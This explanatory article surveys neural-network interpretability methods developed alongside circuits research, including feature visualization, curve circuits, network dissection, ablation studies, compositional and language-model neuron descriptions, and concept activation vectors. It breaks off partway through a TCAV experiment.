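# Interpretability methods developed beside circuits research, 2017–2022, and what became of them

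## Neurons, directions, gradients and the circuits approach

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what trained neural networks have learned and how they turn inputs into outputs. It is needed because people don't write the rules a network follows. Engineers choose the network's layout and a training procedure, and an algorithm then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. The resulting rules can't be seen just by looking at the numbers.

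Between 2017 and 2022, several groups worked on interpretability largely apart from one another. In computer vision, researchers matched neurons to labelled concepts and drew heat maps over images. In natural language processing, they trained small classifiers on the internals of language models and argued over whether a model's attention explains its output. A small group around Chris Olah, first at Google, then at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, took the more laborious approach of reverse-engineering networks neuron by neuron and weight by weight, which they called circuits research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, presents all of this as one history, though most of the people involved did not see it that way at the time.

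### An image inside a convolutional network

The network that Olah's group studied most was InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs of the ImageNet collection. A photograph, of a Labrador for example, enters the network as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The network is a stack of *layers*, each of which turns one set of numbers into another.

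In a *convolutional* layer, each *neuron* has a small grid of *weights*, numbers that training has set. The network lays the grid over a patch of its input, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and replaces a negative total with zero (a step with the name ReLU). The result is the neuron's *activation* at that spot:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

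The grid slides across the whole image, so one neuron produces a map of activations, called a *channel*. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) presents a layer's activations as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and one for the channels. The next layer takes that cube as its input. Neurons in later layers respond to more abstract features. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) lists the order as edges, textures, patterns and parts of objects. The last layers reduce the activations to one score for each of 1,000 classes.

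A network need not represent each concept with a single neuron, so researchers also study *directions*, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations 3, 0 and 2. The direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) turns them into a single number, 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. Researchers can read that number, or change it by adding a multiple of (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the activations. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A *linear classifier* compares such a number with a threshold. For example, it might label an input "dog" if the number is above 2 and "not a dog" if it is below 2. Training finds the weights and threshold that best separate labelled examples.

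A neuron's effect on the dog score can be estimated from the *gradient*, the amount by which the score changes per small change in the neuron's activation. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes the gradients for all neurons and pixels in one backward pass. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a simple estimate of a neuron's contribution, its activation multiplied by its gradient. *Ablation* is a cruder method that sets the activation to zero, runs the rest of the network again and measures the change in the score.

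A gradient-based estimate of a neuron's contribution can disagree with the effect of ablating the neuron. If the score is max(0, x − 2), where x is the activation, then at x = 3 the gradient is 1 and the estimated contribution is 3 × 1 = 3. Ablation lowers the score from 1 to 0, a drop of only 1. The gradient is the slope at the current activation, and setting the neuron to zero may move it far from that point.

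### A sentence inside a transformer

Language models since about 2018 have mostly been *transformers*. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Give it "The keys to the cabinet" and it has to predict what follows. Each token starts out as a list of numbers, and each layer adds to that list without replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream*:

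new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles each token separately and contains neurons of the weighted-sum kind. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an *attention head* scores how well that token matches the tokens available to it, which in models like GPT-3 are the token itself and the earlier ones. The head converts these scores into shares that add up to one, called *attention weights*. It then uses the weights to average vectors computed from the available tokens, and adds a transformed version of that average to the current token's list.

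In the phrase "the keys to the cabinet", a head at "cabinet" might place 0.7 of its attention on "keys" and spread the other 0.3 over other words (the numbers are invented). The head can then move the information that the subject is plural to "cabinet", where the model must choose between "are" and "is" as the next word. Elhage and colleagues stress that one set of parameters determines *where* a head takes information from and another determines *what* it takes. A large attention weight therefore indicates that information may have moved, but not what that information was.

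Directions matter even more here than in vision models. One could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. A single coordinate of the stream therefore has no special claim to mean anything. (Neurons inside the MLP are different, because ReLU and functions like it act on each of them separately.)

### Feature visualization

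One way to find out what a neuron responds to is to collect the photographs that activate it most, but these also contain things that merely accompany the cause of the activation. *Feature Visualization*, published by Olah's group in the journal Distill in 2017, describes how to generate an image for the neuron instead. The method starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to every pixel, adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats. Whatever ends up in the image is there because it increased the neuron's activation.

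Optimizing the image without constraints produces high-frequency noise that excites the neuron strongly but looks like nothing in a photograph. This noise is closely related to the adversarial examples that fool classifiers. To avoid it, researchers penalize or blur away high frequencies, or they jitter, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns robust to such changes remain. They can also restrict the search to images that a second, generative network can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear how much of the picture came from the neuron and how much from the second network.

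Even a clear optimized image can mislead about what a neuron detects. For one neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1, the image suggested the top of a dog's head. The group then optimized several images together and rewarded them for differing from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they all shared a fur texture. The photographs that activated the neuron were also consistent with fur detection, and included a spoon with roughly the texture and colour of dog fur. Another neuron's optimized images showed cats, foxes and cars, which led the group to doubt that neurons are the right units of meaning.

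### Three claims and a circuit made of curves

A picture of what excites a neuron does not show how the network computes the neuron's response. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Zoom In* with three claims. They called the claims speculative and modelled them on Theodor Schwann's 1839 claims about cells, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

1. *Features* are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, often to single neurons, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
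2. Weights connect features into *circuits*, subgraphs of the network that people can also understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks (*universality*).

Their main example was a family of curve detectors. In a fairly early layer of InceptionV1, ten neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover all 360 degrees. The previous layer contains cruder curve detectors. The group interpreted the 5 × 5 grid of weights connecting each cruder detector to each finer one, with one weight for each relative position.

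When the cruder and finer neurons prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along an arc shaped like the curve that the finer neuron detects. Around the arc, the weights are close to zero or slightly negative. If five cells on the arc have a weight of 1 and the cruder detector fires at 2 in all five, the finer neuron receives 10. A fragment of curve that activates the cruder detector in only one of those cells contributes 2. The finer neuron therefore responds to many small stretches of curve that line up into a longer one. When the two neurons prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the total. The arc of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one finer detector to the next.

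This is simplified in places. Olah and colleagues produced the grids they display by multiplying out two successive convolutions and ignoring the ReLU between them, and they did not work out the role of many smaller weights.

To test whether these neurons detect curves, Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand for *Curve Detectors*, without seeing how strongly one chosen neuron had responded to them. That neuron fires in just 11% of cases. When it fires strongly, the image nearly always contains a curve of the right orientation. Weak responses are harder to interpret. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's average output, and Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to misfires and to faint curves that the labelling missed. That is plausible, since they could show faint curves in many of the images, but the test covered only one neuron out of ten, and the labeller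 was also an author.

The more persuasive test came in *Curve Circuits*, where Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using the algorithm they believed they had found. Its neurons responded to synthetic curves much as InceptionV1's do, over a range of radii and orientations. That would be hard to achieve with a badly mistaken account of the algorithm, though synthetic curves are an easier test than photographs.

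Circuits higher in the network combine recognizable objects. One neuron detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. The next layer then spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly respond to dogs. The group named this arrangement superposition.

Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for universality was anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and neurons that respond to a boundary between coarse and fine texture, in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1. Six years later, the claim is only partly supported. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak version, in which different models arrive at similar computations. They find less support for a strong version, in which the internal representations themselves converge, because the similarity measures it relies on have proved fragile.

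The programme's standard of proof set it apart. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. This standard limited the programme's scope, and thousands of hours of study had covered only neurons and small subgraphs of a single vision model.

### From vision models to transformers

Circuits research moved to language models in December 2021, when Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, including Olah, published a framework for what they called "mechanistic interpretability". They studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and traced a simple form of learning from context to what they called induction heads. They had much less success with MLP layers, which contain a transformer's neurons, and described this as a major weakness of the work.

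The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) later made headway there. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to reproduce the activations accurately, with a penalty for using many directions at once. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as the layer has dimensions, and researchers hope that each entry stands for one recognizable feature. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the original vision model.

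### Three questions

Researchers use these methods to answer different questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

A saliency map is meant to show which inputs mattered to a model's output. For the Labrador, it might highlight the pixels of the ear. Karen Simonyan and colleagues (2014) computed such maps from gradients. Maps of attention weights, which Kevin Clark and colleagues (2019) studied in Google's language model BERT, seem to be the equivalent for text, but researchers dispute whether they are.

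A saliency map can highlight an ear without showing whether the network represents an ear, fur or just an edge. Other methods are used to study what information is present inside the network. Feature visualization, whose core idea goes back to Dumitru Erhan and colleagues (2009), does this for single neurons and directions. Network dissection, from David Bau and colleagues (2017), matches neurons to labelled concepts. Been Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced concept activation vectors, which are directions for concepts that people choose. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict a property from the activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio (2017) used them to follow information from layer to layer, after related work on language from 2015. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues (2023) were among those who brought sparse autoencoders to language models.

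*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes a distinction that divides this group. Some researchers start from a component and ask what its role is, as with a sparse autoencoder. Others start from a role, such as "detects stripes", and look for a component that fills it, as with a probe, so they can only find roles they thought to look for.

A probe may detect "floppy ear" in a layer even if no later layer uses it, so probing alone doesn't show how the network computes its output. To show that the network uses a feature, researchers have to trace the weights, as in the curve circuit, or intervene in the computation. Jesse Vig and colleagues (2020) intervened in language models by swapping activations between inputs and measuring the effect on the output.

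| Question | Method family | Founding paper | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | Saliency maps | Simonyan and colleagues | 2014 |
| | Attention maps of transformers | Clark and colleagues | 2019 |
| What information is present inside? | Feature visualization | Erhan and colleagues | 2009 |
| | Network dissection | Bau and colleagues | 2017 |
| | Probes | Alain and Bengio | 2017 |
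| | Concept activation vectors | Kim and colleagues | 2018 |
| | Sparse autoencoders on language models | Cunningham and colleagues | 2023 |
| How does the network compute its output? | Circuits | Olah and colleagues | 2020 |
| | Causal interventions on language models | Vig and colleagues | 2020 |

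## Network dissection: matching neurons to labelled concepts

Feature visualization produces a picture, but a person still has to decide what the neuron detects. That is slow in a network with thousands of neurons, and two people may disagree. Network dissection replaces this judgement with a score. It uses images in which people have already marked concepts such as lamps, dogs and striped surfaces. For each neuron, it finds the concept whose marked areas best match the places where the neuron fires, and gives the neuron that concept's name. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) did this for every neuron in a layer, so it could also compare whole networks by the number of concepts their neurons matched.

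### The algorithm

The MIT group first merged five image collections into a dataset called Broden (for "broadly and densely labelled"). Its 1,197 concepts include scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

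For each neuron, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run all the Broden images through the network and record the neuron's activation at every location.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, interpolating between the values. (Maps in late layers are coarse. In the network VGG-16, a 224 × 224 image ends up as a 14 × 14 map.)
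4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map exceeds the threshold. These form the neuron's mask.
5. Compare this mask with the mask of each concept, using the *intersection over union* (IoU):

IoU = pixels in both masks ÷ pixels in at least one of the masks

6. Give the neuron the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

Both pixel counts are totals over all the images labelled for that category of concept, so each neuron gets one score per concept for the whole dataset. The number of *unique detectors* in a layer is how many different concepts its neurons match, so ten neurons labelled "dog" add one to this count.

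Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 4,000 pixels, and the two masks share 400 pixels. The union is 1,000 + 4,000 − 400 = 4,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400 / 4,600 = 0.087. That is more than twice the cut-off, so the neuron counts as a lamp detector. Yet 60% of its active pixels are not on a lamp, and it misses 90% of the lamp pixels. With masks of these sizes, an overlap of 193 pixels would have been enough to pass the cut-off.

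This is a weak match, but a little less weak than it looks, because the 0.5% threshold keeps the neuron's mask small. Even a neuron that fired only on lamps would score 0.25 in this example, and one that fired at random locations would score below 0.005.

A neuron with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 trained to recognize scenes such as airfields and hangars. A segmentation network drew the concept masks for this study, and the activation threshold was 1%. One neuron matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09, although "airplane" was not among the training labels. Used alone to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes, this neuron was 85.6% accurate on a balanced test, where guessing would get 50%.

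The threshold affects the label. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the original study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried looser thresholds and got more labels for colours and textures. Two neurons that matched paintings and horses at the 0.5% threshold both matched "brown" best at a looser one. A dissection label therefore describes a neuron's strongest responses, and the neuron's weaker responses may follow a different pattern. Cammarata's hand-labelling of a curve detector, by contrast, covered the whole range of activations.

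### How people rated the labels

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed paid raters 15 images per neuron, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of those regions. The network was AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, trained to recognize scenes. The ratings cover only neurons whose interpretation people had already agreed on.

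| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons people could interpret | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human-written label judged descriptive | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Dissection label judged descriptive | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The labels work best in the last layer, where objects dominate. Even there, raters accepted the labels for 71% of 194 neurons, or about 138, which is just over half of the layer's 256. They accepted only 39% of dissection's texture labels at conv5, against 96% of the human-written ones. Some errors come from gaps in the vocabulary. For example, people described one neuron as "horizontal lines", which Broden has no entry for, and dissection labelled it "crosswalk". Raters saw only the images that activated each neuron most, so the test gives little evidence about the rest of a neuron's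 behaviour.

### Rotating the axes

A more basic worry is that the labels might fit random combinations of neurons as well as they fit single neurons. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that such combinations looked just as meaningful. If so, a neuron would be an arbitrary direction in the network's activation space, and labelling neurons would reveal little about how the network organizes its information.

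Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They applied a random rotation, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of all 256. With only two neurons, *a* and *b*, a rotation might produce 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* and 0.6*b* − 0.8*a*. The rotated layer contains the same information, and if the next layer first reverses the rotation, the network's outputs don't change. But the number of unique detectors fell by 80%, with smaller drops for smaller rotations.

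Accuracy may be preserved here only because the next layer undoes the rotation, so in the longer study Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers from scratch on the rotated activations. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the later layers without a rotation. A network can therefore be about as accurate with far fewer neurons that match a labelled concept.

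This is good evidence that training aligns some concepts with individual neurons, plausibly because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. It also gives some support to the circuits researchers' habit of starting from neurons. However, random mixtures are a weak baseline, and neurons can beat them while still being worse than carefully chosen directions. A single label is also bound to be incomplete for a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things.

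### Comparing networks

The group used a single number per layer to compare how many nameable neurons different networks had. Among networks trained on the same data, ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on scenes produced more detectors than training on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because a network has to recognize objects to tell a kitchen from a bedroom.

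Networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to colour greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its inputs had no colour. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made AlexNet slightly more accurate (50.5% against 50.0%) but much less interpretable by this measure.

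The ranking of architectures may partly reflect layer size, because a layer with more neurons has more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues list this among the method's biases. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of neurons, VGG came first. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer also produced more detectors, while accuracy stayed about the same.

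They also tracked individual neurons while retraining an ImageNet network on scenes. One neuron changed from a detector of white dogs into a detector of waterfalls. Of the layer's 256 neurons, 139 kept their labels, and most of the others switched to a concept with a similar shape, texture or colour. The labels show that the dog neuron changed, but one would have to examine its incoming weights to find out what it had reused.

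### Do selective neurons matter to the output?

A neuron can match lamps well and have no effect on what the network outputs. In 2018 a group at DeepMind argued that researchers had been paying too much attention to neurons with a clear preference. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each neuron's *class selectivity*:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

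Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The group then ablated neurons one at a time and recorded how much this increased the network's loss (its error on test images).

Selective neurons were no more important than others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage done by ablating it was 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that rely on highly selective neurons, or on images that maximize a neuron's activation, may be misleading.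 But they noted that they had measured selectivity only for the output classes and not for features such as wheels, the kind dissection mostly finds.

The MIT group replied within months with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). The paper confirmed that ablating one neuron barely changes overall accuracy, but argued that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Ablating a neuron that responds to beds in a scene classifier lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points on one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. More than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer caused a drop of over 10 points in some class when ablated, and more selective neurons tended to cause larger drops.

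The drop in the worst-hit of 365 classes will be partly due to luck. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions in the same layer. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than ablating neurons did, which makes their main finding hard to dismiss.

The dispute then shifted to whether networks *need* to learn selective neurons. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation cannot settle this, because it shows only whether a trained network relies on such a neuron. Several neurons may also carry the same information, in which case removing one does little harm even if the information is important. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports this kind of redundancy, along with neurons that matter to most classes, to a few or to none.

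To get around these problems, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks do not have to learn selectivity, and that in some cases it impairs them. The article suggests that examining selective neurons may be a red herring. That goes too far for someone trying to understand one particular trained network, because the network could depend on its bed neuron even if it could have learned to work without one.

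The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues examines this dependence in the most detail. They ranked the 512 neurons in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at recognizing ski resorts in the training images. According to dissection, the top four detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed sets of neurons and measured how well the network distinguished ski resorts from all other scenes in new images, a test on which guessing would get 50%.

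| Neurons removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes followed the same pattern. On average, removing a class's 20 most important neurons reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, and keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

So the network does use its snow neuron to recognize ski resorts. But the ablations don't show whether the later layers require snow and mountains together or simply add up the evidence. They also don't show how earlier layers detect snow. Tracing the weights, as in the circuits account of the car neuron, can help answer both questions.

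### Editing generated images

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns random numbers into an image and a second network is trained to distinguish the generator's images from real photographs. The effects of a generator's neurons are visible in the image. These neurons fire before the image exists, so one that matches trees may help to draw them but can't be detecting them.

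The group first dissected the generator by comparing activation maps with the objects in the finished image. They then forced chosen sets of neurons off (to zero) or on (to a fixed high value) and measured the difference:

causal effect = average area of the object with the neurons on − average area with the neurons off

The researchers searched for the set of neurons with the largest effect, because objects usually depend on more than one neuron. In the later study, turning off the 20 neurons that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels from generated pictures of churches. The buildings remained, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had been.

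The method was also used to improve generated images. Some neurons were active wherever the images had visual glitches, and a person found 20 of them among 512 in about ten minutes. Turning these off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14, while turning off 20 random neurons left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired images 72.4% of the time.

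Other edits only partly worked. Turning off neurons could remove most people and curtains from conference rooms, but only shrank the tables and chairs. Switching on the "door" neurons at a spot on a building added a door in a fitting style, but doing so in the sky or on a tree added nothing. Bau and colleagues list among their open questions why a door cannot go in the sky and how the later layers cancel the signal. These questions concern the weights and connections between layers, which a circuit describes.

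The 2020 study also gives a reason not to rely on one neuron per concept. A neuron that matched windows predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a generated kitchen would have a large window, but many images had large windows when the neuron was inactive. Presumably other neurons can produce windows too.

### From single words to combinations and formulas

Dissection gives one neuron one word. Researchers soon relaxed both halves of this.

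Fong and Vedaldi's *Net2Vec* (2018) matched each concept to a combination of neurons. A layer usually has far fewer neurons than there are concepts worth representing, so they expected networks to use combinations. For each Broden concept, they trained a set of weights over all the neurons in a layer so that the weighted sum of their thresholded activations marked the concept's pixels. These weights amount to a direction for the concept. The combination did at least as well as the best single neuron for 91.6% of concepts in AlexNet's first layer and 75.7% in its last convolutional layer. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training images or very small objects. For objects, performance peaked at about 16 neurons.

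They also found that the dataset-wide IoU hides failures on individual images. On many images of dogs, the best single "dog" neuron scored zero, often because its activation never passed the threshold. Neurons also often responded to several concepts. One, for example, was active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

The comparison on new images shows that information about most concepts is spread over several neurons. As with a probe, this doesn't show that later layers use the same combination of neurons.

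In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) still labelled single neurons, but with a logical formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" instead of one word. Their search starts from single concepts. At each step it extends the ten best formulas by one concept, using AND, OR and NOT, and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. Network dissection had labelled one neuron in a scene classifier "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, which included baseball fields and tennis courts and excluded football fields, raised the IoU to 0.17. The neuron seems to detect sports grounds in general.

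The average IoU over 512 neurons rose from 0.059 for single words to 0.099 for formulas with up to ten concepts. Some increase was inevitable, since a longer formula has more ways to fit. Still, the formulas helped separate two kinds of neuron. The researchers inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% represented a meaningful combination, such as different kinds of tower, and 31% were polysemantic.

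They also used the formulas to fool networks. They worked with the last layer before the output, where a single weight connects each neuron to each class, so they could see which classes a neuron supported. The neuron for water that isn't blue supported "swimming hole". When they coloured the water in a photograph of a swimming hole blue, the network's prediction changed to "grotto", as did the predictions of several other networks.

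The researchers found similar results in a language model that classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron fired when the second sentence contained "nobody", and made the answer "contradiction" more likely. Given a first sentence about three women preparing a meal, the model correctly answered that "The ladies are cooking" follows. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the first neither implies nor rules out, the model answered "contradiction".

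The better a formula described a neuron in this model, as measured by IoU, the less accurate the model tended to be on the inputs that activated that neuron. The correlation was −0.60, compared with +0.31 in the vision model. A neuron that can be described by a simple rule about words is probably following a shortcut.

These experiments are closer to circuits research than the rest of the labelling work, because they use a neuron's meaning together with a weight to predict the effect of a change. But they cover only the final step of the computation, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as proof of cause and effect. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) also point out that the formulas describe only the highest activations. They instead divide a neuron's activations into several ranges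 and search for a formula for each.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

Formulas still depend on a fixed list of concepts. MILAN, a method from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), generates free text instead. It learns from over 50,000 descriptions that people wrote for sets of image regions, each set taken from the 15 images that most activated some neuron. For a new neuron, it chooses the description with the highest value of

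log p(description | regions) − λ log p(description)

The first term favours descriptions that fit the regions. The second, weighted by λ, penalises phrases that are common everywhere, such as "objects". MILAN produced "dog noses" where a person wrote "noses", and "diagonal lines" where a person wrote "horizontal lines".

MILAN is less tied to a list of concepts than dissection, but it still depends on the people who wrote its examples. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate such descriptions, notes that needing this dataset of human-written descriptions limits MILAN on other tasks. Similarity to human descriptions is also an indirect test of MILAN's output. *DeViL* (2023), a rival method, scored 0.382 on one such measure against MILAN's 0.362, but both could score well with phrases that sound right and fail to predict when the neuron fires.

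Once language models started writing descriptions of neurons, researchers began testing those descriptions by how well they predicted activations. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The approach needs no labelled dataset. A language model reads texts that strongly activate a neuron and proposes a description, which researchers can then use to predict the neuron's activations on other texts. Two of the co-authors, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, had worked on the curve circuits, so by then circuits researchers were themselves labelling neurons automatically.

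A single description works badly for neurons that respond to several things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the work of describing a neuron among language-model agents. One lists everything the activating texts might have in common, another splits the list into separate conditions, and a third groups similar conditions. For each group, a fourth agent writes a description, tests how well it predicts the activations, and revises it. Scores level off after about five rounds of revision.

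In three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the method found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 concepts per neuron, depending on the model and layer. These averages depend partly on how finely the method groups the conditions. The descriptions' scores, based on the correlation between predicted and actual activations, ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Revision accounted for 0.05 to 0.10 of that. A correlation of 0.5 explains a quarter of the variation in a neuron's activation, so these descriptions leave most of the variation unexplained. Even a description with a perfect score would only predict when a neuron fires. We would still need the weights to learn what makes it fire and how it affects the output.

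The labelling methods can also be applied to units other than neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a "unit" as any quantity that has a single value for each input, such as a neuron, a direction or an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Automatic labelling has become more useful to circuits researchers because these dictionaries can contain far more entries than anyone could inspect by hand.

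## Concept activation vectors: testing a direction chosen by people

The labelling methods described so far start with a neuron and look for a description of it. People checking a model often start with a concept instead. A doctor may want to know whether a diagnostic model relies on a particular kind of lesion, or an auditor whether a classifier is sensitive to gender. The concept may not appear in any labelled dataset, and it may not match any single neuron.

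*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user defines a concept by supplying example images. The method then finds a direction in one layer's activations that represents the concept, and estimates whether a small step in that direction would raise a class's score. It works on a trained network without retraining it.

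### From example images to a score

Suppose someone wants to know whether a classifier uses stripes to recognize zebras. TCAV takes six steps.

1. Collect images of striped things, and a second set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer. In a convolutional layer, these are the values of every channel at every position, strung together into one long list.
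3. Train a linear classifier to separate the striped images from the random ones. Its boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations.
4. Take the vector at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped images, and scale it to length 1. This is the *concept activation vector* (CAV), *v*.
5. For each zebra image *x*, compute how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move along *v*. This is the directional derivative:

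S(x) = [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε for a vanishingly small ε = ∇h(a) · v

6. Count the zebra images for which this is positive:

TCAV score = zebra images with S(x) > 0 ÷ all zebra images

Here *a* is the layer's activations for the image, *h* is the function that the remaining layers apply to those activations to get the zebra score, and ∇h(a) is the gradient of *h* at *a*. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

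Take a layer with only two neurons, a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) and five zebra images:

| Gradient for the image | Product with the CAV | Positive? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | yes |
| (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 | yes |
| (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | no |
| (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | yes |
| (−1, 0) | −0.6 + 0 = −0.6 | no |

The TCAV score is 3/5. It depends only on the sign of each value, so the image with 0.2 counts as much as the image with 1.0, and the score would still be 3/5 if −0.5 were −50.

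Any two sets of images will produce a CAV, even two random sets. In this example, the direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to the CAV and also scores 3/5, so a score means little by itself. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction, and discard concepts that fail. This reduces the risk that a result depends on which random images were chosen, but the concept images can still be biased. If all the striped examples were also black and white, the CAV could pass the test and still partly represent black and white.

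Similar concepts tend to have similar CAVs, so a user who wants to tell stripes from dots and mesh patterns can replace the random images with examples of those two textures. Kim and colleagues called the result a relative CAV and used it in many of their experiments.

### Zebras, captions and retinas

The first tests of the method used two ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and the later Inception V3. Stripes mattered most for zebras in every layer where the CAVs passed the t-test. Dots also scored high in one middle layer of GoogLeNet, but that result failed the t-test. Red was important for fire engines. Worryingly, the "female" concept was highly relevant to aprons, and one racial group to ping-pong balls, although ImageNet has no labels for gender or race. For dumbbells, 30 search-engine images per concept were enough to identify arms as important. This fits earlier work in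 which images optimized for the dumbbell class also showed an arm.

These results are plausible, but nobody knows for certain what GoogLeNet uses to recognize a zebra. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test case where they could measure what a network used. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of this dataset with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, a picture of a cab always had the word "cab" on it. At a noise level of 30%, each caption had a 30% chance of being swapped for a random word. A network could learn to use the caption, the picture, or both. They measured how much it relied on the picture by testing its accuracy on pictures without captions.

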